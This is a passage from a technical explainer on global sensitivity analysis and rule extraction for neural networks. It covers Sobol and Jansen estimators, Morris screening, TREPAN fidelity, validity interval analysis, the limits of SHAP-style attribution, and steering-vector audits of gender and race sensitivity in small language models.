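with every input between 0 and 1. Their table of exact values lists first-order indices of 0 for $X_2$ and $X_3$ and total-order indices of 0.041, as though the product were a pure interaction. The correct values are about 0.018 and 0.024. One package estimated 0.018 and 0.023, so its estimates were better than the answers they were supposed to match.

We can treat the alarm as the valve network's output, 1 for on and 0 for off, and let both readings vary independently from 0 to 1. The alarm is on when the readings add up to between 0.5 and 1.5, which covers three quarters of the square of possible readings. Each reading then has a first-order index of 1/9 and a total-order index of 8/9. Knowing only one reading therefore does little to predict whether the alarm will sound, although the two together determine it.

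Analysts usually justify ignoring an input by showing that its total-order index is near zero, but a rare but dangerous result may contribute almost nothing to the output variance on which the index is based.

### Sampling and its cost

The definitions suggest a nested calculation: for each of $N$ values of an input, average over $N$ settings of the others. That takes about $N^2$ queries. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses a standard shortcut, which brings the cost for $k$ inputs down to $N(k+2)$:

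1. Choose a range and a distribution for each of the $k$ inputs.
2. Draw two separate tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and a column for every input. Each row is one query.
3. For each input $i$, copy $A$ and replace column $i$ with the same column from $B$. Call the result $A_B^{(i)}$.
4. Submit every row of $A$, $B$ and the $k$ mixed tables to the network.
5. Calculate the indices from the differences between matching rows.

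The last step can use formulas that Jansen published in 1999:

$$\hat S_i=1-\frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(B)_v-f(A_B^{(i)})_v\right]^2}{V(Y)}$$

$$\hat T_i=\frac{\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{v=1}^{N}\left[f(A)_v-f(A_B^{(i)})_v\right]^2}{V(Y)}$$

The estimators use the fact that half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance. A row of $A$ and the matching row of $A_B^{(i)}$ differ only in input $i$, so their differences measure the variance that input $i$ causes while the other inputs stay fixed. By contrast, a row of $B$ shares only input $i$ with the matching row of $A_B^{(i)}$, so their differences measure the variance that remains when input $i$ is fixed.

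Suppose one row of $A$ for the product function is (0.6, −0.5) and the matching row of $B$ is (−0.2, 0.8). The mixed row for input 1 is then (−0.2, −0.5). The outputs for these three rows are, in order, −0.30, −0.16 and 0.10. They contribute ½(−0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.08 to the average for $T_1$ and ½(−0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 0.034 to the average for $S_1$. Over many rows both averages approach 1/9, which gives $T_1=1$ and $S_1=0$ as before.

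*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) describes Jansen's total-order formula as current best practice. Puy and colleagues recommend filling the tables with quasi-random numbers, which spread more evenly than random ones, unless the analyst knows enough about the function to choose something better.

With ten inputs and 1,000 rows, the procedure takes 12,000 queries. Mohammadi and colleagues used 5,000 rows for their four inputs, which takes 30,000 queries. Computing indices for every combination of inputs takes far more. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, give the usual number of queries as $2^kN$, which is over a million in the ten-input case. If the output varies randomly between runs, the analyst may also have to repeat each query and average the results.

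### Screening with elementary effects

When queries are slow or inputs are numerous, an analyst can first use a cheaper method to discard the inputs that do nothing. Max Morris proposed one in 1991. The analyst picks a random starting point and changes the inputs one after another, in random order, without putting any of them back. Each change gives an elementary effect:

$$EE_i=\frac{f(\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots)-f(\dots,x_i,\dots)}{\Delta}$$

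The step $\Delta$ is usually a large fraction of the input's range. One such path takes $k+1$ queries and yields one effect for every input. The analyst repeats this from $r$ starting points, then calculates the mean absolute value and the standard deviation of each input's effects.

Each step still changes only one input, but Saltelli and colleagues classify the method as global because the steps start from many places. For $f=x_1x_2$, the elementary effect of $x_1$ is $x_2$. Over evenly spread starting points, this effect has an average of 0, an average absolute value of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Ten paths, or 30 queries, would almost certainly reveal the influence of $x_1$, which a one-at-a-time analysis from the centre misses.

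The large standard deviation could come from interactions between inputs or from nonlinearity in $x_1$ alone. In $f=x_1^2$, for example, the effect of $x_1$ varies from place to place although no inputs interact. Ten paths can easily miss an effect confined to a small region, so discarding an input on this evidence is riskier in a safety analysis than in ordinary modelling.

### Inputs that move together

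The sampling procedure draws each input independently. When real inputs are closely related, as they often are, the network receives combinations that never occur in real data.

For example, three of the fish network's inputs are the percentages of the stream that consist of runs, pools and riffles, and their averages in the data add up to 100. When the profile method varies an input such as elevation while holding all the others at their maximums, the network receives a stream that is 100% runs, 90% pools and 100% riffles. When the others are at their minimums, all three percentages are 0. Sampling each input independently would also produce many streams whose percentages don't add up to 100. The network returns an output for each of these streams, but no training example constrained what that output should be.

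Pizarroso and colleagues mention that sorting the training records into clusters, and holding the other inputs at the centre of each cluster, gives the profile method more realistic combinations of inputs. This requires deciding how to form the clusters. They prefer to calculate derivatives at the real records, which avoids invented combinations but gives only local slopes.

The Sobol formulas themselves become hard to interpret when inputs are related. Suppose the two valve sensors always agree. Either reading then determines whether the alarm sounds, so both first-order indices are 1, which would normally mean that each sensor alone explains all the variation in the output. But once one reading is fixed, the other cannot vary, so both total-order indices are 0, which would normally mean that neither sensor has any effect. The Shapley value, another measure that Mohammadi and colleagues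 cover, would give each sensor half the credit.

For this alarm, however, the unrealistic combinations matter most. The sensors normally agree, and the alarm exists for when they don't. An analyst who used only records from normal operation would never test it on a disagreement. For safety work, it makes sense to run one analysis on realistic combinations and another on combinations that specific faults could cause, and to report them separately.

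An assessor who cannot query the network can still estimate first-order indices from the developer's records. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, sort the records into bins by the value of one input, calculate the output's variance within each bin, and take a weighted average of these variances. Subtracting that average from the total variance and dividing the result by the total variance gives the input's index. The same $N$ records can be used for every input, so the method suits networks with more than 10,000 inputs.

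This method has two drawbacks for an assessor. With many inputs, noise makes negligible indices look larger than they are. In one test with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 samples, the estimates added up to far more than 1, the theoretical limit. An input can also get a high index only because it is correlated with one that affects the output. If a third sensor tracked the same valve but the network did not use its reading, the index estimated from the records would still be high. A single query that changed only that reading would show that it has no effect on the output.

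### Three recent analyses of neural networks

Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, calculated Sobol indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight inputs. The network has ten hidden units and was 82.5% accurate on 200 test patients. They increased the sample size from 128 to 65,536 before they were satisfied with the precision. At $N(k+2)$ queries per analysis, the largest sample required at least 655,360 queries to a network trained on 500 patients. Glucose, body mass index and age had the highest first-order indices.

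As a check, they retrained the network on those three inputs plus insulin, and it still reached about 80%. A network trained on the other four inputs reached 69%. This is good evidence that the first group carries more information about the diagnosis, but weaker evidence about the original network, because retraining produces a different network. Age and number of pregnancies are also related to each other, and standard sampling would pair the youngest ages with the highest numbers of pregnancies.

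Miao and Matveev call the Sobol method practically impossible for large image networks. They are right about the standard procedure if every pixel value is an input. Even the 32-by-32-pixel colour images in their next experiment have 3,072 values each, and the same sample size would require about 200 million queries.

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, got around this by varying a few properties of the whole image instead of the pixels. Their first network, with 11.7 million parameters, classifies photographs of welds as good or as showing one of five defects. They made 1,000 versions of a single photograph, varying its brightness from zero to twice the original, its rotation by up to 30 degrees and its tilt by up to 20 degrees in either direction.

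They then fitted a surrogate model, a simpler function that approximates the network's outputs. The surrogate was a polynomial chaos expansion, a weighted sum of polynomials chosen so that different terms are uncorrelated over the sampled inputs. The variance of this sum equals the sum of its terms' variances, so the Sobol indices can be computed from the weights without querying the network again. For $f=x_1x_2$ on the range −1 to 1, the expansion has a single term, $x_1x_2$, so all the variance comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

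For the weld photograph, the shares of variance were:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Tilt alone | 0.370 |
| Brightness alone | 0.171 |
| Rotation alone | 0.110 |
| Brightness and tilt together | 0.162 |
| Rotation and tilt together | 0.096 |
| Brightness and rotation together | 0.030 |
| All three together | 0.061 |

The rows that involve tilt sum to a total-order index of 0.69, compared with 0.42 for brightness and 0.30 for rotation. Interactions account for 35% of the variance, and a one-at-a-time analysis would have missed them.

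Their second network checks that workers have fitted the right emblem to cars in BMW factories. The researchers changed the actual lighting and angle in front of a camera and took 100 pictures. Rotation alone accounted for 0.368 of the variance, brightness alone for 0.229, and their interaction for 0.403. Testing rotation and brightness separately would have missed the interaction, which was the largest share.

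Reporting the figures to three decimals overstates their precision. The surrogate's relative error was 0.057 for the weld network but 0.23 for the emblem network, so the emblem indices partly describe a rough approximation of the network. Bahr and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that results for one image hold for others. The figures also depend on the input ranges, and the brightness range for the weld photograph includes zero, where the image is completely black.

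The choice of output also affects the results. The analysis used the log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, instead of the probability $p$ that the network assigns to a class. On that scale, a rise from 0.5 to 0.99 is almost as large as a rise from 0.9999 to 0.999999. Some of the variance may therefore come from changes that would never alter a decision.

### Methods, questions and costs

In the table, $k$ is the number of inputs. The last column assumes ten inputs, and 1,000 samples or records for methods that need them.

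| Method | What the analyst learns | Queries | With ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dither, up and down | How the output responds to small changes near one case | $2k$ | 20 |
| Profile, 50 steps and 5 settings | How the output changes across one input's range | $250k$ | 2,500 |
| Noise perturbation of $n$ records | How much the network's accuracy depends on each input | $n(k+1)$ | 11,000 |
| Morris screening, $r$ paths | Which inputs probably have little effect anywhere | $r(k+1)$ | 110 for 10 paths |
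| First- and total-order Sobol indices | Each input's share of the variance, alone and with interactions | $N(k+2)$ | 12,000 |
| Sobol indices for every combination | Which inputs interact with which | $2^kN$ | 1,024,000 |
| First-order indices from existing records | Each input's share alone, including credit from related inputs | No new ones | 0 |
| Polynomial chaos, up to fourth order | Approximate shares, including interactions | At least one per term | 1,001 or more |

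## Turning the network's answers into rules

The measures covered so far rank inputs or divide up the output's variation, but they don't show when the output takes a particular value. For example, the valve network's Sobol indices show that the two readings act together, but nobody could infer from them that the alarm sounds when the sum of the readings is between 0.5 and 1.5. Pedagogical rule extraction tries to derive such rules from queries alone. If it works, querying a network reveals what the network computes, so the case for black-box analysis is strongest here.

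### Growing a decision tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes TREPAN, a program that approximates a trained network with a decision tree. A decision tree is a flowchart of tests on the inputs. Each case starts at the top, follows the branch that matches each test result, and ends at a leaf, which gives its class. Each path from the top to a leaf is equivalent to an if-then rule.

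TREPAN first runs the training inputs through the network and replaces their original labels with the network's answers, so the decision tree it builds learns to imitate the network, including its errors. It then splits the cases into smaller and smaller groups.

Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data at the lower levels of the tree. One of Craven and Shavlik's datasets covers 303 heart patients. With a tenth held back for testing, about 273 remain, and four even splits leave only 17 in each group. TREPAN makes up the shortage by creating new cases and querying the network for their labels, so that it has at least 1,000 cases before it chooses each split. It draws a random value for each input from that input's distribution in the training data, subject to the tests already on the path. If the path requires an age over 55, every new case is over 55. Dancey (2008), in *Tree Based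 Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, found with a later program of this type that generating more inputs made the tree match the network better on an artificial dataset. But because TREPAN draws each input separately, some of its invented patients combine values that no real patient would have together, as with standard Sobol sampling.

For each split, TREPAN finds the single test that best separates the classes and then tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes if it meets at least $m$ of $n$ conditions. For example, a test might require at least two of chest pain, high blood pressure and age over 60. The program adds one condition at a time and keeps the best result at each step, so it can miss a better combination.

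It also has to decide which group to split next. For each group $n$ it calculates

$$f(n)=\text{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the group, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A group that receives 40% of cases and matches on 90% of them scores 0.04. A group that receives 1% of cases and matches on only half scores 0.005, so it has to wait. This is a sensible way to improve the average match, but it puts rare situations last, and some hazards arise only in rare situations.

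TREPAN makes a group a leaf when the queries give 95% confidence that at least 95% of its cases belong to one class. By the usual binomial calculation, 59 identical answers in a row are enough, though up to one case in twenty at such a leaf could still belong to another class. TREPAN also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 tests to keep the tree readable.

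### Fidelity

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. Here are the results for the heart patients and for a set of DNA sequences in which the task is to recognise promoters, the places where the copying of a gene begins:

| | Heart disease | Promoters |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 303 | 468 |
| Accuracy of the network | 84.5% | 90.6% |
| Accuracy of an ordinary tree trained on the data | 71.0% | 84.4% |
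| Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | 81.8% | 87.6% |
| Fidelity of the TREPAN tree | 94.1% | 85.7% |

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the tree gives the same answer as the network. In Zhou's notation, with $f_R$ for the rules and $f_N$ for the network,

$$\text{fidelity}=1-P\big(f_R(x)\neq f_N(x)\big)$$

for $x$ drawn from the test set. A tree like TREPAN's is a surrogate model, and fidelity is the usual measure of how well a surrogate stands in for the original.

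Both TREPAN trees were more accurate than the ordinary trees, so the network's answers carried useful information. But the promoter tree agreed with the right answers more often than it agreed with the network. The table is enough to estimate how many of the network's errors each tree repeated. Both tasks have two classes, so when tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If the network's error rate is $e_N$, the tree's is $e_R$, and they disagree at rate $d$, then both are wrong on a share $\tfrac12(e_N+e_R-d)$ of the cases. This share is 13.9% for the heart data, or about 42 of the network's 47 errors, and 3.75% for the promoters, or about 18 of 44. A safety engineer studying the promoter tree would have found fewer than half of the network's mistakes in it, even though its fidelity was a respectable 85.7%.

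Higher fidelity does not remove the problem. Suppose an analyst samples 10,000 inputs and the rules agree with the network on 98% of them. The 200 disagreements may all lie close to the border between two classes, where either answer is harmless, or they may all be cases in which the network gives no alarm and the rules predict one. Fidelity is 98% in both cases. If the network sounds the alarm for only 200 of the 10,000 inputs, even the rule "the alarm never sounds" has a fidelity of 98%. The developer does at least know on which inputs the rules and the network disagree, and an assessor should ask for the list.

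The valve network shows how a readable rule can hide a fault. Suppose the rule is that the alarm stays off when both readings are below ⅓ or both are above ⅔, and sounds otherwise. For readings spread evenly from 0 to 1, this rule matches the network on 11/12 of cases, or about 92%. It correctly predicts the false alarm when both sensors read 0.5, but wrongly predicts an alarm for readings of 0 and 0.4, a disagreement the network misses. This error occurs because the network's border is diagonal, and thresholds on single inputs can follow a diagonal only in steps. More steps would raise the fidelity but make the rule longer. An oblique rule, which compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, would describe the same border in one line.

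Fidelity also depends on which inputs the analyst uses to measure it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes complete fidelity over the whole input space from fidelity on a finite set of points. When inputs are continuous, queries can measure only fidelity on a finite set. A reported fidelity therefore needs a description of the inputs used to measure it, just as a Sobol index needs its input ranges.

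A surrogate can also miss what makes the network useful, even when it matches the network well on average. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched their network closely but missed the patterns that made it more accurate than simpler models. In several cases the surrogate predicted the real data less accurately than a linear model trained directly on that data.

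### Proving a rule from the weights

No number of queries can prove a rule about continuous inputs, because the next one might contradict it. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) showed how to prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. The method, validity interval analysis, gives each unit an interval in which its output must lie. To prove that every input in some range belongs to a class, the analyst assumes that one of them does not and looks for a contradiction.

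Take the rule that the valve alarm sounds whenever both readings are between 0.3 and 0.7. The readings then add up to between 0.6 and 1.4, so $h_1$ is at least 0.731 and $h_2$ is at most 0.269. Now suppose the alarm is off for some pair of readings in this range:

1. The output $y$ is at most 0.5, which requires $h_1-h_2\le 0.5$.
2. Since $h_2$ is at most 0.269, $h_1$ is at most 0.769. Since $h_1$ is at least 0.731, $h_2$ is at least 0.231.
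3. For $h_1$ to be that low, the readings must add up to no more than 0.62. For $h_2$ to be that high, they must add up to at least 1.38.

No pair of readings can meet both conditions, so the rule is true. The proof covers infinitely many inputs and shows a fault, because the alarm sounds throughout this range even when the sensors agree exactly.

In larger networks the method works forwards and backwards through the layers, tightening the intervals with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the highest and lowest values a quantity can take under linear constraints. If it finds no contradiction, the rule may be false, or it may be true but the intervals are too loose to show it. The intervals can be too loose because the method handles each layer of weights separately.

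Thrun applied this to a network that models the movements of a robot arm with five joints. Some joint positions would drive the arm into the table it stands on. Starting from single positions, the program widened each range of joint angles for as long as it could still prove the range safe or unsafe. One rule covered 17.1% of all positions with only two conditions, an angle of at most 90.5° at the second joint and at most 27.3° at the third. But the first 100 rules covered only 47.8%, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4%. Rules became narrower near the border between safe and unsafe, so the gaps are probably concentrated where the arm is close to the table. The proofs also apply only to the network, so if it has the arm's position slightly wrong, a proven "safe" rule could still allow a collision.

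Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, explains why such proofs are hard to scale up for networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Checking whether a rule holds everywhere in such a network is co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a rule, but no known method can confirm every true rule in a time that stays manageable as networks grow. Wurm also proves that no finite set of threshold, oblique or m-of-n rules can determine the exact numerical output of a ReLU network unless that output is constant. For example, the rule "for inputs in this range, the output is between 0.2 and 0.3" remains true if inputs in the range swap outputs. A finite list of oblique rules can still describe a ReLU network's yes-or-no decisions exactly, because the network divides its inputs into finitely many regions with straight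 edges, but the list may be far too long to read.

Researchers disagree about how to classify validity interval analysis. Zhou lists it as pedagogical, alongside TREPAN. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* calls it eclectic. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025) counts any method that inspects internal parameters, even partially, as decompositional, which would include validity interval analysis. *Bern2Edge* (2026) describes it separately, as an "activation-aware" technique.

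The confusion arises because "pedagogical" combines two ideas: that the rules link inputs directly to outputs, and that the method ignores the network's internals. TREPAN fits both descriptions, but validity interval analysis fits only the first. It is a white-box method whose proofs depend on the weights, so an assessor who can only query the network cannot reproduce them, and they don't show what queries alone can establish. The two approaches still work well together. Thrun suggests using validity interval analysis to check candidate rules from a decision-tree learner.

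### Single decisions and deep networks

Two popular later methods, LIME and SHAP, also work from queries but usually explain one output at a time. LIME creates many variations of a case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple surrogate to them, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. Variations closer to the original case count for more in the fit, and the weights show which inputs pushed the output up or down. SHAP uses the Shapley value. In its basic form, it starts from a reference case, switches the inputs to their actual values in every possible order, and credits each input with its average effect on the output. With many inputs, it has to estimate this average. If both valve sensors read 1 and the reference case has both at 0, whichever reading changes first turns the alarm on and the other turns it off again. Each sensor's average effect is therefore zero, even though changing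 either one alone would set off the alarm.

LIME's surrogate needs a fidelity check as well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of a linear surrogate fell steeply as networks gained layers, even close to the case being explained. With ordinary decision trees, fidelity levelled off or declined beyond two or three layers, while with a more flexible kind of tree it remained good. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) uses different inputs to fit a local surrogate and to evaluate it, and separately tests whether the variations preserve the relationships between inputs. Both precautions would make sense for TREPAN too.

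Most research on extracting rules from neural networks concerns small networks. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* reviews 81 methods from 89 papers, most of them designed for networks with no more than three hidden layers. According to the review, surrogates fitted to a network's answers are the most suitable option for deep networks because they work with any network structure, but they may not describe the network's behaviour completely or accurately. Even recent decompositional methods typically work only on very small networks, according to *NEUROLOGIC* (2025). Of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed, nearly half were pedagogical, the vast majority were designed for tables of numbers, and only 27 had software that anyone could run.

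Querying a deep network is no harder than querying a shallow one, but the rules still have to refer to the network's inputs. An image network's inputs are pixels, and a threshold on the brightness of one pixel means little to a reader. A tree could instead test properties such as brightness and tilt, which Bahr and colleagues varied in their weld photographs, but its rules would then cover only changes in those properties.

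## How accurate the explanations have proved

An analyst can check a surrogate model by measuring its fidelity. Importance scores are harder to check, because no network comes with correct scores to compare them against. Some researchers therefore train networks on artificial data, so that they know in advance which inputs matter. Others apply a second method to the same network and see whether the results agree.

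### Ranking the inputs of small networks

Two early comparisons came from ecology. In one, Gevrey and colleagues used trout data and ranked partial derivatives first and the profile method second. They also tested a formula that uses the network's weights, and three stepwise methods, which add or remove inputs and record the change in error. The weights formula ordered the inputs well but, like noise perturbation, was unstable. Two improved stepwise methods gave identical results that did not show the inputs' contributions clearly enough, and the classical stepwise method came last. Nobody knew how much each feature of a stream affects where trout spawn, so the study could not measure how accurately any method ranked the inputs.

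Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, raised this objection and repeated the comparison on simulated data in which they had set each input's importance. They measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one. The connection weights method, which the trout study had not included, averaged 0.92. The others, including the sensitivity methods, averaged between 0.28 and 0.74. Connection weights was also the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's algorithm, the weights formula from the trout study, did worst, although ecologists used it most.

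Both formulas are simple. For a network with one hidden layer, let $w_{ik}$ be the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $k$, and $v_k$ the weight from that unit to the output. The connection-weights score is

$$R_i=\sum_k w_{ik}v_k$$

Garson's algorithm uses the absolute values of the weights, so that positive and negative paths can't cancel, and scales the results into shares.

In the valve network, each reading has a path through $h_1$ worth 10 × 10 = 100 and a path through $h_2$ worth 10 × (−10) = −100. The connection weights method therefore gives both sensors a score of zero, although the alarm depends on both. Garson's algorithm gives each sensor half the total importance, which is fair. If the constant in $h_2$ is changed from −15 to −5, the two hidden units become identical and cancel out, so the output stays at 0.007 and the alarm never sounds. Neither formula uses the constants,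 so the scores don't change, but the correct score for each sensor is now zero, which only the connection weights method gives.

If every unit's activation curve has the same slope, the partial derivative reduces to the connection-weights formula. The formula should therefore do well when a network is close to linear, but it can fail badly when an input raises the output in one range and lowers it in another. This may be why later simulations gave different results. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of earlier comparisons and found Garson's algorithm preferable to connection weights in every simulated sample, reversing the 2004 result.

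A black-box method has also done well. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, randomised each input in turn and measured how much predictive ability the network lost. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, this method ranked the inputs correctly every time and did at least as well as connection weights. The low scores of the sensitivity methods in 2004 are therefore weak evidence against black-box analysis in general.

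All these simulations have the same weakness as tests of an explanation. They compare the explanation with the formula that produced the data, but the network may have learned something else. Klimasauskas's network, for example, was slightly sensitive to an input that was pure noise. An explanation that included this sensitivity would score lower for accuracy even though it described the network correctly.

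The difference can be large even when the network makes no mistakes. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested importance methods on data that included suppressor variables, which have no statistical relationship with the quantity to be predicted but help the model remove noise from another input. Suppose one sensor records the pressure in a tank plus electrical interference, and a second records only the interference. A good network subtracts the second reading from the first. A high score for the second sensor would mislead a scientist studying pressure, but an engineer would want to see it, because a fault in that sensor would corrupt the output.

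### Fifty networks trained on one survey

De Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, trained 1,500 networks to predict bus passengers' overall satisfaction from their ratings of 12 aspects of the service. The ratings came from 858 passengers in Granada, Spain, in 2007. The networks came in 30 sizes, with 50 sets of starting weights for each size. Those with six hidden units had the lowest average error. De Oña and Garrido then applied four methods to the 50 networks of that size: profile, noise perturbation, connection weights and partial derivatives.

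Most of the trained networks had an average error below 5%, but their importance scores varied widely. With partial derivatives, any of the 12 aspects could score anywhere from 0 to 100%, depending on the starting weights. The two black-box methods were steadier. With the profile method, the frequency of buses scored above 70% in every network, and with perturbation it scored above 55%.

When de Oña and Garrido averaged each method's scores over the 50 networks, all four methods put frequency, speed and information in the top three, but the sizes of the scores differed. Relative to 100% for frequency, cleanliness averaged 3% with the profile method and 44% with partial derivatives. De Oña and Garrido conclude that an expert has to decide which percentages look most plausible, which weakens the scores as independent evidence.

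Averaging suits a bus company that wants to know what its passengers care about, but an assessor has to judge the one network going into service, and an average over 50 others may not describe it. The variation may also reflect real differences between the networks. Passengers who are happy with one aspect of a service are often happy with others, so two networks can predict equally well while relying on different ratings. In the NeuralSens test, where Pizarroso and colleagues generated the data from a short formula, 50 networks had nearly identical sensitivities. The Granada results are a reason not to expect such agreement on real data.

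### Inferring behaviour from attributions

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its part in one particular output, as SHAP does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such scores. The result applies to methods that are both complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of baseline cases:

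$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-E[f(X)]$$

A method is linear in their sense if, whenever the function is a sum of one-input functions, each input's score depends only on its own term in the sum. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes as GEEX does but calculates them from the weights.

The problem appears even with a single input. Suppose the input ranges from 0 to 1, the baseline cases are spread evenly over that range, and the case to be explained is 0.5. Completeness then allows only one score, the output at 0.5 minus the average output. That score is zero for $f(x)=x$, $f(x)=1-x$ and $f(x)=0.5$, although raising the input increases the first output, decreases the second and leaves the third unchanged. A positive score does not reliably show direction either. The function $4x(1-x)$ has an average of 0.67 and a value of 0.96 at $x=0.6$, so the score is +0.29,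 but its slope there is −0.8.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that some baseline cases lie outside the neighbourhood the analyst is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this second condition. The proof keeps the model's behaviour fixed inside the neighbourhood and changes it outside until the score reaches the required value.

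Now suppose an analyst uses the scores to decide between two descriptions of the model's local behaviour, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any decision rule,

$$\text{guaranteed true-positive rate}\le\text{worst-case false-positive rate}$$

A study of cancer trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. A value near zero can't support that conclusion without further assumptions about the model.

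This is a worst-case result over all the models that the assumptions allow, and training might rarely produce the worst ones. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. The first is a calculation for the functions $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score has the wrong sign 25% to 50% of the time if the baseline average of $X^n$ is between ½ and 1. That condition isn't enough. With $n=2$ and a single baseline case at 0.9, the score is $0.19a-0.1$ and the slope is $2a-1$, so their signs differ only when $a$ is between 0.5 and 0.526, which happens less than 1% of the time. The statement does hold if the baseline values also average zero.

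One set of experiments tested whether attribution scores can predict how a network's output responds to changes in a single input. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. This showed whether raising or lowering the input gave a higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They then tried to predict both results from the attribution scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images, where each pixel counted as an input.

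These experiments used a one-at-a-time sweep of 20 queries per input as the ground truth. The results are therefore evidence against one way of summarising a network's outputs and for querying the network directly.

The theorem does not apply to some methods. If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly. For a small enough change in an input, the gradient and a central difference with a small dither both show whether the output is sensitive to that input. Neither reliably shows the effect of larger changes, as Klimasauskas's network demonstrated. The theorem does not cover Sobol indices, because they don't explain individual outputs.

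Repeated queries also work, on one condition. Suppose the output can never change by more than $L$ times the change in the input. To find out whether an input matters within a distance $\delta$, the analyst submits $n$ random values from that range and looks for a change in the output. If the input has no effect, this test never reports one. If the input can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of detecting it is at least

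$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. For ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries. The analyst also needs a value for $L$, which the queries don't provide.

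Scoring inputs in groups may help with a different problem, correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when the inputs include one group of such features, separate scores cannot represent even some very simple functions, but scores for whole groups can.

### Language models in four simulated decisions

The tests described so far changed numerical inputs. A large language model takes text, so an analyst who wants to vary "gender" or "race" has to decide which words to change. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) compared several ways of varying such attributes on the same models.

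They set up four tasks in which the answer should not depend on a person's gender or race:

- **Credit scoring.** The model rates a loan applicant as a good or bad risk from a written profile. The 1,000 profiles come from a German dataset with 20 facts about each applicant.
- **Trials.** The model chooses between conviction and acquittal, or between life imprisonment and death, when the only evidence is something the defendant said. The 500 pairs of statements have one version in African American Language, a dialect, and one in the mainstream English of white Americans.
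- **University admissions.** The model accepts or rejects an applicant on the basis of grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name.
- **Medical diagnosis.** The model answers multiple-choice examination questions about a patient.

The tests covered three general-purpose models (Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three specialised ones (Saul-7B for law, Fin-Llama3 for finance and Med-Llama3 for medicine). All six have public weights and about seven or eight billion parameters, which is small for a language model.

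The black-box test is ordinary sensitivity analysis applied to text. In the credit task, the researchers wrote "female" or "male" in each profile and left the rest unchanged. They then subtracted the average probability of a "bad" rating for men from the average for women. In the medical task, they changed the patient's stated gender or ethnicity. They used dialect as a proxy for race in the trial task, and first names as a proxy for both race and gender in the admissions task.

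For the white-box test, they removed explicit mentions of gender or race from the text and changed the model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers ran the model on sentences with varying links to femininity and masculinity and calculated the direction in which $h$ changes as the link changes. This direction, suitably scaled, is a steering vector, $v$. They then replaced $h$ with

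$$h'=(h-\rho\,\hat v)+\lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the same direction with length 1, and $\rho$ measures how far the original text already lies in that direction. Subtracting $\rho\hat v$ makes the representation neutral, and adding $\lambda v$ moves it towards one end or the other. They ran every case with $\lambda$ at 11 values from −1 to 1, fitted a straight line to the outputs, and used its slope as the sensitivity score.

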